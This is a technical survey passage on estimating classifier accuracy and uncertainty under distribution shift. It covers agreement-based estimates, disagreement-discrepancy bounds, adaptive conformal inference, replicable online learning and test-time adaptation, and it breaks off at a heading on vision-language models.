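Another way to find the offset is to measure on familiar data how agreement relates to accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do this with a large collection of models that differ in architecture and quality. Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had found that, for many shifts, plotting each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy gives almost a straight line. The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces each percentage with its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Writing *z* for the transform, *A* for in-distribution accuracy and *A*′ for OOD accuracy, the line is

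$$z(A') = a\,z(A) + b$$

Finding *a* and *b* this way takes labelled OOD data. Baek and colleagues noticed that the agreement between pairs of neural networks also falls on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, whenever accuracy does. Agreement needs no labels, so a user can estimate OOD accuracy in four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled familiar inputs.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar inputs and on the new ones.
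3. Transform the agreement rates and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Apply that line to each model's familiar accuracy.

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, so a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should score 88.6% on the new set. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, a similar collection, the slopes of the two lines differ by a statistically significant amount, and for the same model the agreement line gives 87.6% while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

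A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular models of interest. For models *i* and *j*, let *G* be their agreement on familiar inputs and *G*′ their agreement on new ones. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then

$$\frac{z(A'_i) + z(A'_j)}{2} = z(G') + a\left(\frac{z(A_i) + z(A_j)}{2} - z(G)\right)$$

Every quantity on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. The term in brackets corrects for mistakes the models share. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and with three or more models the equations determine each model's OOD accuracy. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on familiar inputs, and they agree on 95% of those inputs and 85% of the new ones. With a slope of 0.85, the estimated OOD accuracy is about 77%, eight points below the agreement rate.

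The table compares the average error, in percentage points, of three kinds of estimate. The second, from Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs below it equals the error rate on those inputs, then counts the new inputs below it. The third uses the agreement rate between models as the estimate of accuracy.

| Shift | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Agreement alone |
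|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife from new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The correction clearly improves on agreement alone. Baek and colleagues claim an average error of at most 2 points where the linear relationship holds, which is slightly too low given the result for CIFAR-10.2. They also write that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where the relationship doesn't hold, but on the wildlife photographs a simple average of the models' confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points.

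The linear relationship does not hold on the tissue and wildlife images. On the tissue images, a straight line explains only 26% of the variation in OOD accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. Models with the same accuracy on familiar data differ widely in accuracy on the new hospital's images, so the first cannot determine the second. This is another case of underspecification, and the method fails where underspecification is severe. Users can detect this failure without labels because agreement also fits a line poorly. In tests by Baek and colleagues across more than 20 benchmarks, a poor fit for agreement went together with a poor fit for accuracy.

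That link is an observation, and nobody has proved that it holds for every shift. It also seems specific to neural networks. For random forests and several other classical methods, agreement often falls on a line, but its slope and intercept differ from those of the line for accuracy. The procedure would therefore give misleading error estimates for the random forests common in materials science.

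Retraining one model with new seeds does not give enough variety to fit the line either, because all the runs have nearly the same accuracy on familiar data and their points form a single cluster. Saving copies of one network at different stages of training provides variety with less compute. With these copies, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

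The correction for shared mistakes also assumes that models share them to a similar extent on new inputs. In Jiang's experiment, the photograph-trained networks were right on 97.6% of familiar photographs and agreed on 96.8%, so they appeared to share few mistakes. On cartoons they agreed 79.0% of the time. Any upward-sloping line would turn these figures into an estimated accuracy above 79%, but the true accuracy was 33%. A user with many models might have noticed that the line fit poorly, but could not have detected the problem from only the pairs in that experiment.

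### Training a second model to disagree

Random variation between training runs may not expose a model's mistakes, so another approach is to search for a classifier that does. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on familiar inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If a simple critic can do both, the familiar data do not rule out the model being badly wrong on the new inputs. If none can, Rosenfeld and Garg take this as evidence that the model's error on them is low.

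Let *D*<sub>new</sub>(*h*, *c*) be the disagreement rate between the model *h* and a critic *c* on new inputs, and *D*<sub>old</sub>(*h*, *c*) their disagreement rate on familiar ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

$$\Delta(h, c) = D_{\text{new}}(h, c) - D_{\text{old}}(h, c)$$

Putting the true labels *y* in place of the critic turns disagreement into error, so Δ(*h*, *y*) is exactly how much the model's error rises under the shift. This quantity is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is then at most

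$$\text{error}_{\text{old}} + \Delta(h, c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

The first two terms are estimated from held-out samples of *n*<sub>old</sub> familiar and *n*<sub>new</sub> new inputs, and the last allows for sampling error. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 40% of new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is 5 + (40 − 3) + 3.4, or about 45%. With only 68 new inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, the last term alone would be at least 18 points.

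The critic is a linear classifier that receives either the network's internal features or its scores for each label. A critic that could represent any function would memorise the familiar inputs, disagree with every prediction on the new ones and give a useless error bound of about 100%. A critic that is too restricted may miss real errors and give a bound that is too low. Rosenfeld and Garg justify the linear form with earlier experiments in which a linear function of a network's features was accurate even under shift. They also argue that the true labels are not chosen to maximise a particular model's error.

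The tests covered 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical pictures. When the critics used the network's scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 points on average. When they used the full features, the bound always held, but the average difference was 28 points. Four estimators based on confidence were closer, with average differences of 7 to 11 points, but they understated the error in 70 to 88% of cases, and did so by more when the shift was severe. The comparison did not include the agreement line.

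An estimator that aims for a central value will be too low about half the time, which gives a bound an advantage in such a comparison. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore adjusted the estimators to be more cautious, using all the datasets except the one under test. The adjusted estimators came close to the intended reliability but did not reach it, and their average errors became larger than that of the bound. This is reasonable evidence in favour of the critic for someone who has to avoid overestimating accuracy.

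However, the word "almost" in the paper's title matters because, apart from sampling error, the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, so a user without labels cannot verify it. Ben-David's odd-and-even construction violates this assumption, because no linear critic can agree with the model on the odd points and disagree on the even points between them. Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted a more practical failure after training methods that deliberately make familiar and new inputs look alike in the network's features, since the critic then has little basis for telling them apart. After such training, the bound from the network's scores held in only 75% of cases.

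A critic can also fall short because of how it is trained. A count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so training optimises a substitute measure. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports that some substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that even optimising them perfectly may not give the greatest possible discrepancy. The error bound can then look tight even though the true error exceeds it. For a related reason, Rosenfeld and Garg had already replaced two earlier substitutes with their own, which gave larger discrepancies.

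A user may only need to know whether a shift is harmful, not how large the error is. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test for this, called the Detectron. It combines classifiers trained to disagree under constraints with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. Because the Detectron tests for covariate shift, it assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed. A negative result may only mean that the sample was too small. The test could also miss a harmful shift if the disagreeing classifiers are poorly trained, for the same reason that poor training makes an error bound too low.

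### When low disagreement is evidence of accuracy

Low disagreement is evidence of accuracy only if the runs could have made different mistakes. Fixing every source of randomness makes the runs agree even when they are wrong. Co-distillation and bagging also reduce disagreement by design, usually by much more than they reduce error. To estimate error from disagreement, someone who uses these methods to stabilise predictions has to measure the disagreement between runs trained without them.

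Even runs that are free to differ can make the same errors when the training data reward the same shortcut in every run. McCoy's BERT models were each wrong on at least 96% of the passive sentences in HANS. With two labels, such runs can disagree on at most about 8% of the sentences on average (2 × 0.04 × 0.96), so treating disagreement as error would have suggested that the models were at least 92% accurate. More generally, two independent runs disagree on at most half of yes-or-no questions on average, so their average disagreement can't indicate an error rate above 50%.

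A critic can sometimes expose a shared shortcut that retraining does not reveal. In the earlier example, every run classified a boat in a driveway as a car because of the background. If the network's features still contain the object's shape, a critic can use it to agree with the network on the training photographs and disagree on the boat. This doesn't work if the network has discarded the shape, because the boat then has the same features as a car on tarmac and the critic must give both the same label.

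Agreement is therefore most informative when the new inputs differ from the training data in ways that earlier tests have covered, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes, and least informative when a feature that predicted the answer in training no longer does. Labelling a small sample of the new inputs is often enough to distinguish these cases. With 100 randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the measured error rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 46-point gap for the photograph-trained networks on cartoons but not a gap of two or three points.

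## Online learning methods with mathematical guarantees

In online learning, the learner predicts the answer for each input, then receives the true answer and updates itself before the next input, much as a weather forecaster does each day. Because the true answers keep arriving, some methods have guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of inputs, including OOD inputs and inputs that an adversary picks to cause mistakes.

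These guarantees are consistent with the impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues, which concern learners without labelled target examples. An online learner receives such labels, but only after each prediction. It may therefore have to make mistakes first, so the guarantees apply to averages over many rounds.

### Regret

No learner can promise few errors on every sequence. If the answers are coin tosses, any learner will be wrong about half the time. Guarantees therefore compare the learner with an alternative. In the standard version of the problem, *N* experts, which could be *N* trained models, each make a prediction in every round. The learner chooses one to follow and then sees how much each expert lost. Its regret after *T* rounds is

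$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)$$

where *a*ₜ is the expert that the learner followed in round *t* and ℓₜ(*i*) is the loss of expert *i*. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the single expert that did best over the whole sequence.

*Robust Online Learning* (2026) states the classic result that if losses lie between 0 and 1, a randomised learner choosing among *N* experts over *T* rounds can keep its expected regret to the order of √(*T* log *N*) in any environment. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) states that this rate is the best possible in the worst case. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, √(*T* ln *N*) is about 152, or 0.015 per round. Exponential weights, one method that achieves this rate, picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights and reduces an expert's weight each time it incurs a loss.

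The randomness is essential. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. An adversary who can anticipate the learner's choice can make it wrong in all *T* rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most half of them, so regret is at least *T*/2. The adversary cannot do this if the learner draws its choice at random after the adversary has fixed the answer.

Low regret does not imply low error. If every expert misidentifies infrared photographs, so will a learner with no regret. Comparing the learner with one fixed expert is also a weak standard when conditions change. Suppose expert A is always right in the first half of a sequence and always wrong in the second, while B does the reverse. Each is wrong half the time, so a learner that is wrong half the time has no regret. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) uses a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which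 compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches at most *S* times. With one switch, the best sequence in this example makes no errors.

### Calibrated probabilities against an adversary

Calibration is also possible on an arbitrary sequence. Older methods achieve it by looking only at past outcomes, so their forecasts can be as uninformative as a 30% chance of rain every day. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, combine these methods with a trained model so that the forecasts keep the model's information:

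1. Divide the range of probabilities into equal buckets, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. Start a separate calibration procedure for each bucket.
3. When the model outputs a probability, find its bucket and use the forecast from that bucket's procedure.
4. When the true answer arrives, use it to update that procedure only.

If the model often gives probabilities between 70% and 80%, but only half of those cases turn out positive, the procedure for that range learns to forecast about 50%.

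Kuleshov and Ermon prove that, for any tolerance ε, the long-run calibration error can be kept below ε while the average loss exceeds the original model's by at most ε. The result about loss requires a proper scoring rule. Calibration can increase other losses, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, a calibrated forecast of one third has an average absolute loss of 0.44, while always forecasting 0 has a loss of 0.33. The same problem affects ordinary recalibration on a fixed dataset.

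Part of the calibration error shrinks over time. Ignoring constants, the faster version of the algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds to reduce that part to a tolerance of ε, which is 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 160,000 for ε = 0.05. With *K* classes, the computation per prediction grows as 1/ε^*K*, which is ten billion for ten classes and ε = 0.1. Simpler approximations may work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

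In one simulation, the original model produced only noise, and the adversary set the outcome to 0 if the forecast was above 50% and to 1 otherwise. The algorithm soon gave calibrated forecasts, though not very accurate ones. An adversary who saw the final forecast could have prevented calibration, because the outcome would then be 0 after every forecast above 50% and 1 after every other forecast. The theory requires the algorithm to randomise its forecast after the adversary has chosen the outcome, so the simulated adversary presumably reacted to the average forecast before the random draw.

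Kuleshov and Ermon also tested two applications. The first was a question-answering system on Free917, a dataset with 641 training and 276 test questions. They ran the recalibration once over the training questions and then the test questions. The system's original probabilities were poorly calibrated below 90%. Recalibration improved their calibration and kept the squared error close to the original system's.

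The other application predicted type 1 diabetes from 447,221 genetic variants in 3,443 people, one person at a time. The original scores were badly calibrated outside the 40% to 60% range. By the end, the recalibrated probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, and their squared error was within 0.01 of the original. Neither application included a deliberate distribution shift, so the evidence about OOD inputs comes from the theorem and the simulated adversary. The reported comparisons are with uncorrected scores, so they do not show how much the method improves on ordinary recalibration.

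### Conformal prediction and why shift breaks it

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. It aims for a chosen coverage, such as 90%. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and its user has 99 recent sales that the model did not train on. The user calculates the model's error on each sale and finds that the 90th smallest is £30,000. For the next house, the prediction set is the model's estimate plus or minus £30,000.

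This works if the 99 old sales and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the interval contains the true price. The argument holds for any model, though a poor model produces wide intervals.

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles, intervals designed for 90% coverage contain about 59% of the true answers. Reweighting the old examples, as in domain adaptation, can restore coverage, but it works only under covariate shift and with an accurate estimate of how the frequency of each kind of input has changed.

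### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the intervals' own misses to adjust their width. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working miss rate αₜ and builds each interval as if the aim were to miss with that probability. After the true answer arrives, it applies the update

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

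α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits offset one miss, so αₜ stays steady in the long run only if about one interval in ten misses.

The proof has two parts. The working rate αₜ can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. When it is below zero, the interval contains every number, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. Adding up the updates over *T* rounds then gives

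$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\left(\alpha T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t\right)$$

Rearranging this and using the limits on αₜ gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the right side is 0.95/(0.05*T*), or 19/*T*. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.019, so the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. The proof uses no property of the data or the model, so it covers any shift, including concept shift.

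A larger step size lets the method react faster but makes the interval widths less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, for which the bound is 181/*T*. At that setting, the bound takes about 9,500 rounds to become as tight as it is after 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.05.

Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) on the daily volatility of stock prices, refitting the forecasting model every day on about five years of data. With a fixed miss rate, coverage moved far from the 90% target, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over any 500 days stayed within the range expected if each interval independently had a 90% chance of being right (a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points). They show four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but report that ACI did well on all 12 they examined.

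The main test divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without this division, errors grew and shrank with the market, and ACI's coverage varied much more.

In a second test, the task was to predict votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, ordered by time zone to imitate the order in which results came in. Coverage with a fixed miss rate dropped when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%. In both tests, the method received the true answer before making its next prediction.

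### What average coverage does not promise

ACI's guarantee concerns the average over time, not any single input. Suppose 80% of inputs are familiar and the intervals miss on 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are OOD and the intervals miss on 40%. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, but the intervals are unreliable on the OOD inputs, where the user most needs them. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than ordinary conformal prediction's but valid under large and unknown shifts.

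Useless sets can also meet the target. Suppose that after a shift, every error is larger than any in the old data, and the old data is never updated. ACI then misses until αₜ falls below zero and the interval contains every number. With the settings above, it eventually repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals followed by a finite one that misses, so coverage in each cycle is exactly 90% even though none of the ten intervals is useful.

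Gibbs and Candès prove a result for single rounds only in a simplified model in which the environment moves between hidden states, and the result requires the shift to be small. If the ideal working rate changes by an average of 0.0001 per round, the bound allows the chance of a miss to differ from the 10% target by about 12 percentage points (root mean square), even with the best step size and otherwise ideal conditions.

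ACI guarantees a weak form of agreement between training runs. Suppose a user trains two networks from different seeds and applies ACI to each on the same stream, with the settings above. After 1,000 rounds, each network's intervals have missed at most 11.9% of the true answers. Both intervals must therefore have contained the true answer, and so overlapped, in at least 76.2% of the rounds. This holds however much the networks' point predictions differ. But very wide intervals would also satisfy the guarantee, and it does not identify the inputs on which the intervals fail to overlap.

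### Replicable online learning

Ahmadi, Bhandari and Blum (2024), in *Replicable Online Learning*, set a much stricter standard for agreement. They extend replicable learning from a fixed dataset to a stream. Let *S* and *S*′ be two independent streams from the same source, and let *R* be the random bits that the algorithm uses on both. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if its actions *a*ₜ satisfy

$$\Pr\left[a_t(S, R) = a_t(S', R)\ \text{for every } t\right] \ge 1 - \rho$$

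A single different action in a million rounds counts as a failure. In the simpler version of the definition, all the data come from one distribution. In the more general version, an adversary chooses a different distribution for each round in advance, and both streams draw from it. Two clinics that use the same software might fit this description if seasonal illness affects their patients in the same way, but the definition would not cover clinics whose patients differ.

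Replicability conflicts with reacting to data. Suppose treatment A is better than B, but B has unusually good results at first. A learner that follows the best record so far starts with B and switches to A once A's record is better. By chance, the switch might happen at round 212 in one data stream and round 230 in another, so the learner's actions would differ for 18 rounds.

Ahmadi and colleagues avoid most such differences by letting the algorithm change its action only at the end of a block. If the blocks are 500 rounds long, the algorithm switches at round 500 on both streams. Near ties at the end of a block could still lead to different choices on the two streams, so the algorithm adds random noise to each expert's record, using the same noise on both. Longer blocks and larger noise make agreement more likely, but they make the algorithm slower to abandon a bad action.

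The table compares the resulting regret for a million rounds and ρ = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Losses lie between 0 and 1.

| Learner | Regret | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | √*T* | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Replicable, one distribution | √*T*/ρ | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Replicable, changing distributions | *T*^(5/6)/ρ^(1/3) | 215,000 | 0.22 |

For changing distributions, the blocks in this example are about 46,000 rounds long, so the learner can change its action only about 21 times. The constants in the proof make the blocks even longer. Average regret still approaches zero as the stream grows, but a million rounds are not enough to make it small.

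When all the data come from a single distribution, the algorithm can use blocks of increasing length, because its estimates improve as data accumulate. A million rounds take only five blocks, the first of 1,000 rounds and the second of about 31,600. If its regret becomes too large, which is unlikely unless the distribution changes, the algorithm switches to an ordinary method. This limits its losses, but identical actions are no longer guaranteed.

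Ahmadi and colleagues prove that regret of order √*T*/ρ is unavoidable for a single distribution, so their algorithm is close to the best possible. For changing distributions with *n* experts, their lower bound is of order √(*T* log *n*)/ρ, which is far below their algorithm's regret on long streams. It remains open whether regret of order √*T* is possible for a fixed ρ.

*Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) shows that an adversary can force regret of order √(*bT* log *N*) when rounds come in many equal batches of size *b*. The algorithm for changing distributions already has regret of this order for its block length. This suggests that choosing a better action at the end of each block would help little, and that a substantial improvement would need shorter blocks or another way to ensure agreement.

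*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) considers problems in which the learner sees only the result of the action it took. For a fixed distribution, replicable algorithms have almost the same regret as ordinary ones when *T* is large, and the paper extends this result to problems with constraints. As with a fixed dataset, an algorithm can choose the same actions across runs and still be wrong.

### Late and missing answers

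Answers often arrive long after a prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study ACI when each answer arrives τ rounds late. With a delay of five, the result of round 1 first affects round 6, which then affects round 11. The method therefore splits into five copies of ACI, each with a fifth of the rounds. Applying the earlier bound to each copy gives 19τ/*T*. With a delay of ten, the bound reaches 0.019 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 rounds with a delay of one.

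How much a delay matters in practice depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes patterns in the errors to fade. In simulations where each error resembled the previous one, this ratio explained the quality of the intervals well. It was less informative when only the size of the errors persisted, or when the data switched between hidden states. In those cases, it mainly indicated whether scaling the errors by their expected size would still help.

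Several methods try to make ACI adapt faster. Some change the step size during use, and some of these limit regret within every window of a given length, so that a long period of good coverage cannot hide a short period of bad coverage. AcMCP, which Wang and Hyndman published in 2026, predicts part of the next error from earlier ones instead of adjusting only after a miss. It was tested in simulations with forecasts up to three steps ahead.

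In online learning, the correct answer to a prediction may arrive late or never. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves coverage guarantees when answers can be missing or up to *D* rounds late, but the step-size terms in its bounds are multiplied by *D*. Its experiments test only a one-round delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a limit on how many pending cases a system can track. If the system can track only one case, each answer either arrives immediately or is lost.

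Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the learner never finds out whether its prediction sets were right. In each round, it either outputs a set or asks for the true label, for example by passing the case to a human expert. It asks at random, so the labelled cases give an unbiased estimate of how well each threshold for including labels would have done on the whole stream.

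The method turns a regret bound into a coverage guarantee. A set that contains the true label earns a reward between β and 1, with larger rewards for stricter thresholds, while a miss or a query earns nothing. A learner that always output every label would earn β per round, so the best threshold earns at least that much. Since the reward is never more than 1 for a correct set, average coverage must be at least β minus the regret per round. With *M* thresholds and a query probability of ε, Skalse and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

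$$\frac{\ln M}{\eta} + \varepsilon T + \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,T$$

where η controls how quickly the method changes its preferred thresholds. They recommend a query probability of *T*^(−1/3), which is 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million. With 11 thresholds, the guaranteed coverage is then β minus 41 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, but β minus only 4 points after a million. The guarantee counts queries as misses, so coverage among the sets actually produced can be higher.

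Choosing when to query based on earlier results cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. Querying less often also makes the last term larger, and that term grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A model that adapts without labels has no such guarantee.

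## Trials and field reports of models that adapt after deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, which learns from the true answers, it learns only from the model's own predictions. The evidence for it therefore comes from experiments, and the first results were better than the later ones.

### How Tent adapts a network

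Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt an image classifier by making its predictions more confident. They change only its normalisation layers, which rescale each signal *x* inside the network:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, which an ordinary network stores during training. The scale γ and shift β are trained weights, and together they make up less than 1% of the network. Tent works as follows:

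1. Discard the means and standard deviations stored during training.
2. Take a batch of new images and calculate μ and σ from that batch, one layer at a time.
3. Output the predictions for the batch.
4. Calculate the average entropy of those predictions, and move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on damaged photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often right and heavier damage raised the entropy.

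Tent reduced the error rate on the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10 photographs from 40.8% to 14.3% when it adapted to the whole test set before making its final predictions. On ImageNet-C, which contains 75 damaged copies of each ImageNet test photograph, its error rate was 44.0% when it adapted as the images arrived. The best earlier method had an error rate of 47.4% and needed special training.

Much of the gain came from the first three steps, which involve no learning. Recalculating μ and σ alone brought the CIFAR-10 error down to 17.3%. Lowering the entropy reduced the error by only three more points on CIFAR-10 and by about six on ImageNet-C.

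Tent also failed on one of the harder shifts. When a network trained on handwritten digits was adapted to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, adapting lowered the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%.

### Why lower entropy can mean more errors

Suppose a classifier has two labels and gives an image a score *z*, which the softmax function converts into a probability *p* for the first label. The entropy *H*, measured with natural logarithms, changes with the score at the rate

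$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises a positive score and lowers a negative one, which makes the model more confident in each prediction it has already made. The formula doesn't use the true label, so this can strengthen useful features if most predictions are right, but it strengthens the mistakes if most are wrong.

Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially, by giving all the probability to the leading label. They try to prevent this by adjusting weights that a whole batch shares, but a batch can also have a trivial solution, in which the model gives every image the same label with certainty. Suppose three images have scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, and the only adjustable weight is a constant added to all three scores. By the formula, the first two images pull the constant up with strengths of 0.21 and 0.20,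 and the third pulls it down with a strength of 0.12. The constant therefore grows until the third image changes label, after which all three images pull it up.

Later methods try to prevent this. EATA updates the model only on predictions whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR looks for weights in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the entropy, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that EATA's developers found that adapting on high-entropy inputs can harm performance. But an entropy threshold cannot remove confident mistakes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still names unreliable self-supervision as the weakness of methods that adapt an ordinary model without labels.

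Recalculating μ and σ makes the answer for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Suppose a signal has the value 6 for one photograph. In a batch with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, it becomes 1. In a batch with a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation, it becomes −1, which a ReLU unit turns into zero. Small batches make this worse because their estimates of the mean are noisier.

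The order of the inputs matters for a similar reason. If a camera records a hundred buses in a row, a model that adapts by labeling every image "bus" will be correct on that batch but will mislabel other objects in the next. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so their results do not cover long runs of a single class.

### Long streams and periodic resetting

The early tests were also short. They usually restarted the model for each type of damage, whereas a deployed model would keep adapting as conditions changed. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as those in earlier benchmarks. Each image has two kinds of damage, and over time one fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The mix keeps each stream's difficulty constant. An unadapted ResNet-50 scores about 34% on the easy streams, 17% on the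 medium ones and 2% on the hard ones. Each level has nine streams, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of damage.

Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed once its accuracy falls below the unadapted model's. CoTTA learns from the predictions of a second, slowly changing copy of the network and resets 0.1% of the weights at each step. EATA penalises weights for moving away from their original values, and ETA is EATA without that penalty. Press and colleagues' own method, RDumb, lowers the entropy with a filter like EATA's and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50, in per cent. The first column of results is for an older benchmark of 750,000 images.

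| Method | Older benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA appeared stable on the older benchmark but collapsed on the medium and hard streams. EATA was the only earlier learning method that did not collapse with the ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, below both the unadapted model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%). Recalculating μ and σ from scratch for each batch beat the unadapted ResNet-50 on every benchmark in the table.

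Resetting works because models adapt faster than they collapse. In tests on separate kinds of damage, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The reset interval mattered little once it was long enough. On held-out types of damage, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

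Press and colleagues write that RDumb matches or beats the earlier methods on all the benchmarks they considered, which holds for the ResNet-50's average results but not for every network. Of nine architectures, RDumb beat EATA on seven in the medium streams and five in the hard ones. On the hard streams, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation, 8.6% with EATA and 8.0% with RDumb, so resetting did not always prevent collapse as the paper defines it.

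Someone who runs such a model would want a warning before it collapses. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights keep growing as the entropy falls, but the growth became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* describes AETTA, a method that estimates accuracy without labels by measuring how much predictions made with dropout disagree. The simplest form of that check would miss the worst failure, in which the network gives every image the same label, because the predictions would not disagree.

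*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and because no single reset interval is likely to suit every stream. If recovery takes about 200 of every 1,000 batches, the model runs below its best for up to a fifth of the time. The paper reports that its own method performs about as well as RDumb without an interval to tune. It also finds that long-run adaptation causes trouble under shifts other than artificial damage, such as a change from photographs to drawings.

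### Vision-language and language models

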